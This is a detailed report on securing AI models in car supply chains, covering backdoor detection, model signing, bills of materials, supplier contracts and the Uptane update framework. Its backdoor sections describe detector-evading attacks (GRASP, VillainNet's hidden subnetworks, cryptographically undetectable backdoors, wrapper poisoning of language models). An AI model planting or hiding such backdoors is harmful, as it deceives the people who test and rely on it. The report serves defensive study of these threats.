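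The object detection results come from ODSCAN, a scanner built for networks that find several objects in one image. It scans a network in a few minutes, while older scanners took an average of 50 hours. In its developers' tests on 594 networks, ODSCAN correctly classified 94% as backdoored or clean, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed backdoors from false alarms, but even if all of the roughly 36 mistakes were false alarms, ODSCAN would have wrongly flagged about 12% of the 304 clean networks.

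These results are weak evidence about large driving models. None of the rounds with reported trigger-reconstruction results tested a network that plans a car's path. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, even though some detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in 2024. They list models with more than seven billion parameters among the program's gaps, and the reasoning network in Alpamayo 2 Super has 32 billion.

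### Why clean networks set off alarms

A clean network can learn a shortcut that looks like a backdoor, even though nobody planted it. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, the network may treat grass as evidence of a cow. TrojAI calls such weaknesses "natural trojans". In one experiment, a clean network performed markedly differently on images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those taken at other times.

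These shortcuts make it hard to set a threshold for an alarm. In clean object detectors, a search can find patches that change the network's answer more than 50% of the time. In backdoored ones, ODSCAN often recovers only an approximate trigger, which works 50% to 70% of the time. A success rate of 55% could therefore come from a clean or a backdoored detector, so ODSCAN also uses the network's confidence for each object.

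Another TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, checks whether a reconstructed trigger only adds the features that normally distinguish two classes. For example, if a patch turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 by drawing something like an 8, the network is working correctly. Adding Ex-Ray to the ABS scanner improved the scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%.

A false alarm can still be useful to a car maker. If a small patch can reliably fool a clean network, the network has a safety problem even though nobody planted it. The supplier can respond by adding training photographs that teach the network to ignore the patch.

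### Triggers that are hard to reconstruct

Reconstruction relies on the trigger being small and always the same. It can work poorly when one class has several triggers or when a trigger looks like normal data. The BadDreamer trigger would be difficult to reconstruct because it is a rider, which is an ordinary part of a road scene and looks different from every angle.

Results from a 2024 competition varied with the kind of trigger. The organizers planted 16 backdoors in an image classifier, and one TrojAI team tried to reconstruct recognizable pictures of the triggers. Survey participants then chose the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the trigger was a clownfish patch, but only 5% to 27% of the time for four triggers that changed the style of the image, such as a wood-grain texture. A trigger based on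 dirt or evening light would probably be more like these style changes than the clownfish patch.

Attackers can also design a backdoor to defeat the search. A reconstruction method looks for the trigger by following gradients, adjusting a candidate step by step in the direction that makes it work better. A TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP that changes the gradients around the trigger so they no longer lead to it. The attack evaded gradient-based detectors while the backdoor kept working.

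### VillainNet and the hidden configuration

All these methods assume the tester examines the same network that will run in the car. That may not be true of a SuperNet, a large network containing many smaller subnetworks that share its weights. A car's software could pick a large, accurate subnetwork for slow driving in a storm and a smaller, faster one for high speed in clear weather. A SuperNet can contain up to 10^19 subnetworks.

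*VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) confined a backdoor to a chosen subnetwork of a SuperNet. Ordinary poisoning spreads through the whole SuperNet because its subnetworks share weights. VillainNet's training encourages the backdoor in the target subnetwork and discourages it in the others, more strongly the more they differ from the target.

The team attacked two kinds of SuperNet on CIFAR10, a benchmark of tiny photographs, and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs. The trigger was a colored square. They report attack success of about 99%. Half of their 24 main tests reached that level, and the full range was 75.0% to 99.9%, with an average of about 96%. The backdoor sometimes also worked in subnetworks they hadn't targeted. In one test aimed at a different subnetwork, the largest one responded to 72.3% of triggered images.

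To measure how well the backdoor was hidden, Oygenblik and colleagues ran twelve attacks on one SuperNet with the traffic-sign images and sampled 1,000 subnetworks after each. They counted a subnetwork as detectable if its attack success rate was more than two standard deviations above that of an unpoisoned network. Depending on the attack, between 4 and 67 of the 1,000 were detectable, so a tester would need between 15 and 250 samples on average to find one. The average across all twelve attacks was 66 samples. With ordinary poisoning, one sample was enough.

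### What 66 samples would achieve

If each sampled subnetwork has an independent 1-in-66 chance of revealing the backdoor, the probability of finding it within 66 samples is 1 − (65/66)^66, or about 63%. With 200 samples, it rises to about 95%. For the best-hidden attack, where 4 in 1,000 subnetworks reveal the backdoor, 66 samples would give only a 23% chance, and reaching 95% would take about 750 samples.

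That takes a lot of computing time, but it is possible. TrojAI limited each scan to ten minutes in one of its object detection rounds. At ten minutes each, 200 scans would take 33 hours on one computer, and 750 would take about five days.

But the figure of 66 makes testing look easier than it is, because the researchers didn't run a detector. They measured attack success with the trigger they had planted, which a real tester wouldn't know. In the best-hidden attack, the most affected of the 1,000 subnetworks responded to only 11.1% of triggered images, compared with at most 3.4% in the unpoisoned SuperNet. A detector searching for a patch that works on nearly every image would probably find nothing there.

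Testers need to check only the subnetworks that the car selects, not all 10^19, because the attacker gains nothing from the others. The sampling experiment doesn't account for this. If the car switches between 20 fixed configurations, the supplier can scan those 20 and block the rest. This works only if the supplier controls the list and the software that chooses from it.

### What VillainNet didn't show

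Press coverage made the attack sound much more dangerous. According to Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, a triggered backdoor would give attackers "control of the targeted vehicle" and let them hold a taxi's passengers hostage.

The networks in the experiments sorted images into classes, and an attack succeeded when a network put a marked image in the wrong class. The experiments used no real or simulated vehicle. A misread sign could make a car drive at the wrong speed, but it wouldn't let anyone steer the car or lock its doors.

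Georgia Tech also claimed that the weakness could affect any autonomous vehicle that runs on AI. But the attack requires a SuperNet, and the team tested only SuperNets built with one framework, Once-for-All. The attacker also has to corrupt the SuperNet's training and learn how the car chooses a subnetwork. The paper's storm scenario is an illustration, and the researchers don't identify a production car that works this way.

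### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can plant two kinds of backdoor that no efficient test will find, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One kind of backdoor uses digital signatures, which cars also use to check who signed an update. The attacker adds a signature check to the network. Anyone with the secret key can then alter an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the network gives the answer they want. Without the key, a tester who can only run the model has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

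The other is hidden in the random numbers that training starts from. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data but replaces those numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. A tester can read every weight and all the training data and still be unable to tell whether the network is clean.

| | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in the random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | Any classifier | Two simple types: random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer |
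| What the tester can do | Run the model on chosen inputs | Examine the weights and training data |
| What the attacker must control | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Unproven assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |

In both cases, "undetectable" means that no test can find the backdoor in a reasonable amount of computing time, though a tester with unlimited time could.

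### Why detectors are still worth running

The stronger proof doesn't cover the networks used in cars. A modern image encoder has many layers, all adjusted during training, and it is an open question whether its weights can hide a backdoor equally well. The signature proof covers any classifier but assumes that the tester can't look inside it. That assumption fits a car maker with only a compiled file better than it fits a supplier with the original weights.

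A signature backdoor would also be hard to use on a road, because camera noise and blur would spoil the small, exact changes it needs. As with the faint patterns in Poison-then-Hide, the attacker would probably have to alter the digital frames, and would already need considerable access to the car to do so.

The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but a detector only has to catch the ones attackers actually plant. Many attackers would poison training data because they have no access to the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted this way are unlikely to be undetectable by their strict definition.

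A recent theoretical result supports this view, though it concerns a different task. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can teach a network the rule for recognizing a trigger only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the network can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by repeating the training. Such an attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

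The defender still has to get the examples, which would usually come from deliberate attack exercises or from investigating an incident. Kaneko's result therefore doesn't help a supplier decide whether a new encoder has a backdoor. It would be more useful after a series of strange misreadings, when investigators have suspicious images and want to know what else would trigger the same behavior. The accompanying experiments used language models, so it is unclear how many photographs investigators would need for a vision system.

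Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss defenses that don't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. This would suit a supplier that rents computing power better than one that downloads a finished encoder. The customer could also add random noise to every input to disrupt the small changes an attacker makes to trigger the backdoor. But the attacker can respond with larger changes, such as a sticker on a speed-limit sign, and noise strong enough to hide the sticker would probably also make the speed limit unreadable.

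### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on the detector. Suppose, for illustration, that a supplier puts the chance of a backdoor in its encoder at 1%. If the encoder passes a detector that catches 45% of backdoored networks and raises false alarms on 5% of clean ones, that chance falls to about 0.6%. With a detector that catches 80% and has the same false alarm rate, it falls to about 0.2%. A pass provides no evidence against kinds of backdoor that the detector can't detect.

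An alarm from the weaker detector would raise the estimated chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 8%, so most of its alarms would still be false. The supplier should investigate before discarding a year's work. Running a second detector that works differently is a sensible next step, since in TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

The supplier can measure a detector's performance on its own product by planting backdoors in test copies of the recognizer. If the detector catches all 20 planted backdoors, the supplier can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. If it also flags none of 60 clean copies, the false alarm rate is probably below 5%. This takes 80 training runs, and the result doesn't apply to triggers the supplier didn't think of.

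If a network passes the scan, the car maker can reasonably believe that it is unlikely to contain the kinds of backdoor the detector has been shown to catch, but can't conclude that it has no backdoor. The result applies only to the version and configurations that the supplier tested, so the car maker should ask for a new scan after any fine-tuning, and for evidence that the file it received came from the scanned network.

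## How can a car maker check a model that arrives inside a supplier's SDK?

A car maker can check that a model hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, and can ask for a record of how the supplier made it. Neither shows whether the model contains a backdoor. Looking for one requires testing the network itself, but models in an SDK often come in a form that rules out most tests. The car maker then depends largely on what the supplier has agreed to disclose.

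### What the supplier delivers

A collection of open models is the easiest kind of delivery for a car maker to inspect. Texas Instruments offers both trained and precompiled networks, and its SDK includes a tool that downloads the compiled ones straight to the device. Each network's folder also contains the original, uncompiled version. The company's guide doesn't mention a signature check on the downloads.

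A car maker that has the whole folder can scan the original network for backdoors. It should also recompile that network and compare the result with the compiled files it received, because those files may contain a different network.

Other deliveries reveal less. A supplier may send only the compiled files, build the network into an encrypted library, or sell a complete ECU with the software already installed. For the traffic-sign recognizer, the differences would look roughly like this:

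| What arrives | What the car maker can examine | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Original network with its settings | Weights, gradients, label table | Training data and earlier history, unless the supplier discloses them |
| Compiled network only | Scores for any image, and the settings if they are in readable files | The original weights and their gradients |
| Encrypted or binary library | The answers that the library's functions return | The network, the label table and often the scores |
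| Finished ECU | The speed limit that the unit sends to the rest of the car | Which program produced an error, or how many networks the unit contains |

A finished ECU may also report only the model's final answer and not its confidence scores, which can hide clues that the model is poisoned. For example, an odd mark on a sign might lower the recognizer's confidence in "30 km/h" from 99% to 60%. A tester who saw that drop would want to know why, but the final answer would still be 30 km/h.

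Car makers may know little about a model's history, whichever way it arrives. VicOne's *The Living Risk Hiding in Automotive Supply Chain* claims that most car makers rely on outside partners to train and supply generative AI models, often using data the car makers have never seen. VicOne sells security products to these companies and gives no survey figures to support this claim, but its description matches the route the traffic-sign encoder took.

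### One component in several brands

An SDK vendor sells the same component to many customers, so a poisoned model in an SDK could reach competing car brands at once. The four PerfektBlue flaws mentioned earlier were accidental programming mistakes in a Bluetooth component, but they show how far shared software can spread.

The component, BlueSDK, comes from the Berlin company OpenSynergy. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems*, the security company PCA Cyber Security used the flaws to run commands on head units from Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda. A fourth car maker, which PCA didn't name, also used BlueSDK. An attacker would have to be within Bluetooth range and pair with the head unit, which on some systems requires the user's approval.

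PCA reported the flaws in May 2024, and OpenSynergy (2025) says it supplied patches to its customers about four months later, in September. The patches still hadn't made it through the supply chain to some car makers in June 2025, more than nine months after that.

Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* explains that the fix had to go through the head unit's manufacturer and then the car maker before it reached dealers. (The article relies on the eSync Alliance, which promotes over-the-air update technology.) The trade site Information Security Buzz reports that the unnamed car maker's security team hadn't received the patch through the normal channels. Some patched head units were still vulnerable, probably because their manufacturers maintained several firmware versions and hadn't fixed all of them the same way.

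Each additional company in the chain can hold up a warning. If three companies each independently pass on 90% of warnings promptly, only about 73% (0.9³) reach the car maker promptly.

A poisoned model would probably take longer to fix than the flaw in OpenSynergy's code, which the company could correct once with a patch sent to everyone. A vendor that discovered a backdoor in a shared encoder would have to replace the encoder, and every customer that had fine-tuned the old one would have to fine-tune the replacement.

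Outsiders would also have more trouble finding a poisoned model than a flaw in ordinary code. PCA's researchers had no source code for BlueSDK and found its flaws by analyzing compiled programs, according to CyberInsider. That approach wouldn't work on the sign recognizer's weights, which contain no instructions to trace.

### How model signing works

A signature lets the recipient detect any change made after the publisher signed the model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared format for these signatures from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

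The publisher's software computes a hash, or checksum, of every file in the package and puts the hashes into a list. The publisher then signs the list with a private key that nobody else should have. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

The recipient uses the publisher's public key to check the signature on the list, recomputes the hashes of the files it received, and compares them with the list. The check fails if a hash differs or a listed file is missing.

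Signing one list is safer than signing each file separately. Suppose output 17 means "30 km/h" in version 3 of the recognizer and "80 km/h" in version 4. If someone combined version 3's weights with version 4's label table, the recognizer would report a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. The files' separate signatures would both be valid, but the combination wouldn't match either version's signed list.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises publishers to sign a model as soon as they have created it, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. Recipients should verify the signature right after downloading the model and again just before loading it. In the traffic-sign case, the supplier would check the encoder's signature before fine-tuning it, and the car maker would check the signature on the finished package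 before integrating it.

### Whose signature is it?

Anyone can sign a model, including an attacker. If someone publishes a poisoned encoder under a name like "meta-1lama" and signs it, the signature will be mathematically valid. The car maker has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept, and reject all others.

That requires a trustworthy copy of the publisher's public key or certificate. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the catalog that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the catalog might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, as with the model and checksum in the ONNX case. A supplier can avoid this by getting the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and keeping its own copy.

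Attackers can also steal a private key and sign their own models with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by using certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how its signing service ties each certificate to the identity of a developer or an automated training job and records the signature in a log. A company that watches the log can notice if an insider signs an unauthorized model in its name. A supplier that wants to keep its products secret may prefer to run a private version of the service, and the OpenSSF format supports this too.

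### Who signs models today

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and its instructions use the DashCamNet model as an example. Signature checks are therefore practical for at least some networks that a car supplier might use. The commitment covers NGC, but the Alpamayo weights described earlier are on Hugging Face, so a team that downloads them there has to check whether they are signed.

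Elsewhere, adoption seems to be at an earlier stage. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated the format, but describes Kaggle's work as an experiment and a prototype. The prototype signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Red Hat offers the signing tool as a technology preview, according to its *Model Transparency*. The tool's developers still labeled it "alpha" in October 2025, on the page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

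A car maker can ask suppliers to use the format now, but some public models may not be signed. If the original publisher didn't sign the encoder, the supplier can sign the copy it approved. That signature lets the car maker detect later changes to the file, but it can't show whether someone changed the file before it was signed.

### Recording how the model was made

The publisher's signature on the encoder no longer applies once the supplier changes the file. CoSAI therefore recommends that a company sign the new version each time it changes a model, and pass on what it verified about the original.

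CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim identifies the exact file, such as a recognizer with a certain hash. A provenance claim adds how the signer made the file and from what, for example by fine-tuning a certain encoder on certain photographs. A property claim describes how the model behaves, such as 98% accuracy on a named test set. Companies can start by signing finished files, then link those signatures to the models the files came from, and eventually use software to check the claims against company rules. For example, a rule might reject any model trained on unapproved data.

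These claims are only as reliable as the company that makes them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that repeating a training run doesn't give exactly the same weights. An outsider therefore can't repeat the supplier's fine-tuning and compare hashes to confirm that the supplier used the encoder it named.

Compilation is usually repeatable, so if the supplier provides the uncompiled recognizer, the compiler version and all the settings, the car maker can compile the recognizer itself and compare the result with the delivered file. Matching hashes are strong evidence that the delivered file came from that recognizer, as long as the compiler itself is sound. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because some compilers time several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, which can vary between runs.

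The supplier can train the model on a platform that automatically writes and signs the training record. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents one such platform and notes that most mainstream ones are designed more for ease of use than for verification. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) lists others that use special hardware to prove what ran on a machine. These platforms would make it harder for a dishonest employee to record the wrong encoder, but they wouldn't help if the right encoder was already poisoned.

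Records also have to connect across companies. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing formats for build records, such as SLSA and in-toto, can't represent the full history of an AI model, which may have several parent models from different organizations. The OpenSSF format also uses in-toto, but for the simpler job of listing files and their hashes.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so that a company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. A bill of materials for AI also lists the models, datasets and training details. There are two competing standards for AI bills of materials.

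SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has separate sections for AI models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that the AI section covers a model's identity and version, architecture, training data and settings, and known limitations. The other standard, CycloneDX, first covered ordinary software and later added fields for machine learning.

The bill-of-materials formats SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 both have gaps that matter for a car. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared them and found that neither had a proper place to record changes such as quantization, the safety of the file format, or the results of tests on the running model. Companies can add their own fields. One research project, described in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), added the hash of the model file or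 its ONNX export to CycloneDX. But if suppliers all invented different fields, a car maker would struggle to search them together.

Missing information is a bigger problem than the choice of format. Erfan and colleagues used an automatic tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The bills always included the fields that CycloneDX requires, but they often contained little or nothing about limitations, safety risks or intended use. A bill of materials can therefore pass a format check even if a car maker can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

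A model's ancestry is also often hard to trace. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% named their training datasets in the site's standard fields. Some of the others were presumably trained from scratch, but an empty field doesn't distinguish them from models whose base model was left out.

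A bill of materials is also easy to edit. In a proposal for a new internet standard, Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model's history without any cryptographic proof. The supplier can at least protect the document from later changes by including it in the signed package.

### A record for the traffic-sign recognizer

The following record would cover the recognizer from the first download to delivery. It includes more than the standards require because the experiments described earlier show that backdoors can enter through training images, labels and teacher models as well as the encoder.

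| Part of the record | What the supplier enters | What the car maker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Publisher, version, download source and hash | Find affected products if someone reports a problem with the encoder |
| Sign photographs | Source and hash of each collection, and any model that labeled the images | Trace poisoned images or labels |
| Fine-tuning | Training program, settings, and hashes of the network before and after | See which encoder the supplier says it started from |
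| Teacher model | Name and hash, and what the student copied, or "none" | Judge the risk that a backdoor passed to the student |
| Conversion | Tool versions, settings, sample images and target chip | Repeat the conversion |
| Finished package | Hashes of the compiled network, image settings, label table and the program that runs the network | Detect a changed or swapped file |
| Tests | Detectors, results, and the hash of the network tested | Check that the results apply to the delivered version |

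The supplier should write "none" where something doesn't apply, so that a blank always means missing information. It should also sign each step's record when the step is complete, since a record reconstructed two years later from emails and memory is much less reliable.

The car maker also needs to record which vehicles received which version. If researchers later report that an encoder is poisoned, the car maker can search for the encoder's hash and find every affected product and car. Without the record, it would have to ask each supplier, which would ask its own suppliers, as happened with the PerfektBlue fix.

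### When an honest supplier signs a poisoned model

Suppose the encoder already contained a backdoor when its publisher signed it. The supplier verifies the signature, fine-tunes the encoder, records every step accurately and signs the result. The car maker then checks the supplier's signature and finds that all the hashes match, but the recognizer still reads a marked 30 km/h sign as 80.

CoSAI acknowledges that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. Under its approach, each recipient decides whose claims to trust and stops trusting anyone who makes a false one. This works against a supplier that lies about its training data, but it does little when the supplier doesn't know about the backdoor, because that supplier has made no false claim.

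Signed claims about a model's properties have a similar weakness. A signed statement that the recognizer is 98% accurate is useful, but the backdoored version in the earlier example would be 98% accurate too. A signed report of a backdoor scan is more useful, but it has the same limits as the scan.

CoSAI also says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hosting site altering a model, but this is true only if recipients verify every file they use against a key they have good reason to trust. Even then, signing doesn't protect against changes made before the publisher signs the model.

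### Files outside the signature

Signing only the weights leaves the rest of the package open to change. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) demonstrate this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, using language models and models that also process images. They left the weights unchanged but altered the program that prepares the model's input and edits its output (the wrapper) and a settings file that the wrapper reads. The hidden behavior appeared only when the altered wrapper and the matching settings were used together, so inspecting either file alone was less likely to reveal it.

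The researchers used harmless changes, such as adding a visible notice to the model's answer. In the five main tests, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs when there was no defense. When signatures covered the model but not the wrapper and settings, it still appeared in 75% to 82%. Partial signing probably caused little of that reduction, because a signature on the weights can't stop a change in another file. Arif and colleagues attribute the rates below 100% to how each task displayed and processed the answers, and to filtering by the defenses.

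Ordinary accuracy tests did little to reveal the altered wrapper. The model answered 62.1% of a set of questions about images correctly with the clean wrapper and 61.4% with the altered one, because the underlying answers hardly changed.

The study did not test car software, and the attack also needs a secret value on the system where the model runs, which might be hard to arrange in a vehicle. But a traffic sign recognizer has comparable parts. Its wrapper crops the camera frame and looks up the sign's name, and a settings file controls both steps.

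A signature that covers the whole package would block the attack if someone altered the files after signing, because their hashes would no longer match. Arif and colleagues reason this from the design rather than from an experiment. The car maker should therefore ask for one signature over the network, settings, label table and wrapper, and reject packages with unlisted files. The signature wouldn't stop an attacker inside the supplier who altered the wrapper before signing, so someone also has to read the wrapper code.

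### What a contract could require

Most of the remaining gaps concern information that only the supplier has. The car maker can ask for this information in the purchase contract, whatever vehicle rules demand of suppliers. Four terms would help most.

The supplier could disclose every base model, including teachers and models that labeled training data, and require the same from its own suppliers. This takes little work if the supplier already keeps records. The supplier may object that its choice of encoder is a trade secret, especially if the car maker also buys from competitors. As a compromise, it could keep the list private but promise to confirm whether a particular model is on it within, for example, two working days. The car maker could then respond to a public warning, although it couldn't look for risks on its own.

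Access to the unencrypted network would let the car maker run the detectors that need gradients, but it would be harder to get, because anyone with the weights could copy a product the supplier may have spent years developing. Keeping the weights secret only partly prevents this, since a customer can already run the product on its own photographs and train an imitation on the answers. Copying would still be much easier with the original weights, so the supplier's concern is reasonable.

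If the supplier agrees, the car maker's engineers or an independent laboratory could test the network on the supplier's premises, running the detectors on the supplier's computers and taking away only the results. They should also watch the supplier compile and encrypt the tested network, and record the hash of the final file. Otherwise the car maker could not tell whether the delivered file contains the network they tested.

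Those results would stay meaningful if the supplier had to report any new base model, new training data, different quantization settings or new compiler version before delivery. Suppliers with many customers may find this slow, so the contract could allow routine changes to the surrounding code with a simple updated record and require new tests only when the network changes. The PerfektBlue case suggests that suppliers should also have to send security warnings directly to a named contact at the car maker, as well as through the usual chain of companies.

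Audit rights would let the car maker check that the records are true. An auditor could pick one delivered version and ask the supplier for the encoder, photographs, training logs and test results behind it. The supplier would have to keep this material for as long as the cars are in use, which may be expensive for large video collections and difficult where privacy rules limit storage. Suppliers would not want a separate audit by every customer. A single independent audit that several car makers accept would cost less and expose the design to fewer people.

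For every product, the easiest contract terms to justify are those that require the supplier to disclose its base models and give notice of changes. Testing the unencrypted model makes most sense when the model can affect how the car drives. A display that shows road signs may not justify that testing, but cruise control that follows the signs probably does.

A large car maker can make such terms a condition of purchase. A small one that buys a standard SDK from a major chip vendor may have to accept the vendor's terms, or choose a less accurate recognizer from a supplier willing to disclose more.

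## What does a secure update system stop, and what does it let through?

A good update system stops attackers from sending cars software that the car maker never approved, even if they have stolen some of the signing keys. It also makes it hard to reinstall an old version or combine files that don't belong together. But it lets through a poisoned model that an authorized supplier has signed, because it checks who signed a file and whether the file has changed since, not how the model behaves.

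Uptane, an open framework for vehicle updates, is one example of a secure update system. It closes the kind of security gap that attackers exploited in the DoFun head units, which accepted unsigned commands.

### Where Uptane comes from and who uses it

Uptane adapts The Update Framework (TUF), which protects software updates on ordinary computers. Work on TUF began in late 2009 and drew on earlier research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Drive's *Top OTA Expert Shows How State Actors Hack into Your Car* lists Cloudflare, Docker, IBM and Microsoft among the companies whose update systems rely on TUF. Cappos and his associates then built Uptane for cars, which contain many computers, some too weak to check more than one signature.

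The current Uptane Standard is version 2.1.0, from June 2023. It sets requirements that a car maker can meet by writing its own software or buying a system.

It is unclear which car makers do either. NYU's *Uptane Releases V.1.1.0 of its Standard; Introduces Deployment Best Practices* (2021) mentions the suppliers Airbiquity and HERE, and Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system that many large car makers use. But car makers that use Automotive Grade Linux don't necessarily use its Uptane component. Uptane's deployment guide lists commercial versions from the same two suppliers but names no car maker as a user. Another known user, Toradex, makes small computers for medical and industrial equipment.

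### Two repositories and four signing roles

Car makers want to decide quickly which car gets which software. The server that makes these decisions has to sign them, so its keys must always be online, where an intruder could use them too. An intruder can't reach keys kept offline, such as on a USB stick in a safe, but someone has to fetch them for every signature. According to the Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), earlier systems forced car makers to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle and withstanding an attack on the server.

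Uptane uses two repositories. The Image repository holds the files that ECUs install, called images, and signed descriptions of them, called metadata. People run it, sign the metadata with offline keys, and may add new images only every few weeks. The Director repository is automated and uses online keys. It looks up each car in a database and signs a list of the images that car should install. An ECU that makes the full set of checks installs an image only if the metadata from both repositories match.

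Each repository has four signing roles with separate keys. The last column shows Uptane's example of how many keys the Image repository could require.

| Role | What it signs | Keys required |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each image, and which suppliers may sign their own | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | The current version of every Targets file | 1 of 2 |
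| Timestamp | The latest Snapshot file, so that cars can tell whether anything is new | 1 of 2 |

Requiring several keys makes theft much harder. If an attacker had a 1% chance of stealing each key, independently of the others, the chance of stealing at least three of four would be about 4 in a million. In practice, thefts are less independent, especially if the same people look after several keys.

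For a supplier that signs its own images, Uptane recommends requiring a signature from at least one of two keys, so that the supplier has a spare if it loses one. With the same 1% risk per key, an attacker would have about a 2% chance of stealing a usable key, twice the risk with only one key. The guide recommends requiring more signatures for suppliers whose software runs on many ECUs, which should apply to the supplier of a recognizer used in a million cars.

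### One update, from upload to installation

Suppose the supplier has finished version 4 of the traffic-sign recognizer. It packs the compiled network, the label table and the surrounding code into one image. It then signs metadata that contains the image's name, size and hash, the type of camera unit it fits, and a release counter that rises with new versions. The car maker has delegated this signing to the supplier, so cars accept the supplier's signature, but only for the supplier's own file names and hardware.

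The supplier sends the image and metadata to the car maker, whose staff check the signature and the hash. Uptane also recommends confirming the hash through a separate channel, such as a video call with a known contact. The staff then add the image to the Image repository, try it on reserved test vehicles, and update the Director's database so that customers' cars can receive it.

One ECU in each car, the Primary, manages downloads for the others. It sends the Director a signed list of the software in the car. The Director sees that the camera unit has version 3, checks that version 4 is compatible with the other software, and signs an instruction to install it on the unit with that serial number. The Primary verifies the metadata from both repositories and checks that the length, hash, hardware type and release counter match. It then downloads the image and computes its hash to check it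 against the metadata.

The camera unit checks the update again before installing it. In a full check, it compares both repositories' metadata, as the Primary did. Weaker ECUs may do a partial check, which verifies only the Director's signature and the image's hash. A unit that can run a neural network is probably powerful enough for the full check. The camera unit then installs version 4, ideally while the car is parked, and sends back a signed report of what it now runs.

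### Old, frozen and mismatched updates

An attacker who wants to install arbitrary software needs valid signatures from both repositories. Other attacks use only genuine files. Suppose researchers discover a backdoor in version 4 and the car maker releases a clean version 5. Version 4 still has a valid signature, so an attacker might try to reinstall it or stop cars from replacing it.

To prevent a return to version 4, an ECU refuses any image whose release counter is lower than the one it has. This works only if the supplier raised the counter for version 5. Uptane describes leaving the counter unchanged as simpler but advises against it, because an intruder on the Director could then reinstall old images. (The counter also gets in the way when the car maker itself wants to go back after a bad release.)

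In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending old metadata so that cars still treat version 4 as the latest. Uptane limits this by giving all metadata an expiry date, and suggests about a day for the Director's frequently renewed files. To check these dates, the car needs a clock that an attacker can't turn back. The guide advises against using GPS as the time source because civilian GPS signals are easy to fake.

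But Uptane can't force an update through. If someone blocks the car's connection, the car can detect that its metadata has expired, but it keeps running the software it has. Drivers would object if a car refused to start whenever it lost its connection for a day. A poisoned model could therefore stay in use in cars that are offline or under attack, even after the car maker has released a fix.

Genuine images for different ECUs can also be incompatible. Suppose the version 3 recognizer sends a speed limit to the cruise control in km/h, while version 4 sends it in steps of 5 km/h. If an attacker updated only the cruise control, the old recognizer would send 30 and the new cruise control would read it as 150 km/h. The Snapshot role lists which metadata versions the repository released together, and the Director is supposed to choose compatible images for each car. An intruder who controls the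 Director can choose an incompatible combination, unless the ECUs check compatibility using information from the Image repository.

### What an attacker can do with stolen keys

The table compares three cases of key theft with one in which nobody steals a key. "Director keys" means the Director's online keys, since its Root keys should be offline.

| Case | ECU with full checks | ECU with partial checks |
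|---|---|---|
| Stolen Director keys | Rejects new software from the attacker, but may miss updates or install a bad combination of genuine images | Installs the attacker's software if the attacker can also send messages on the car's internal network |
| Stolen image keys | Rejects a forged image unless the Director also selects it | Follows the Director, so the stolen keys alone don't help |
| Both sets stolen | Installs the attacker's software | Installs the attacker's software |
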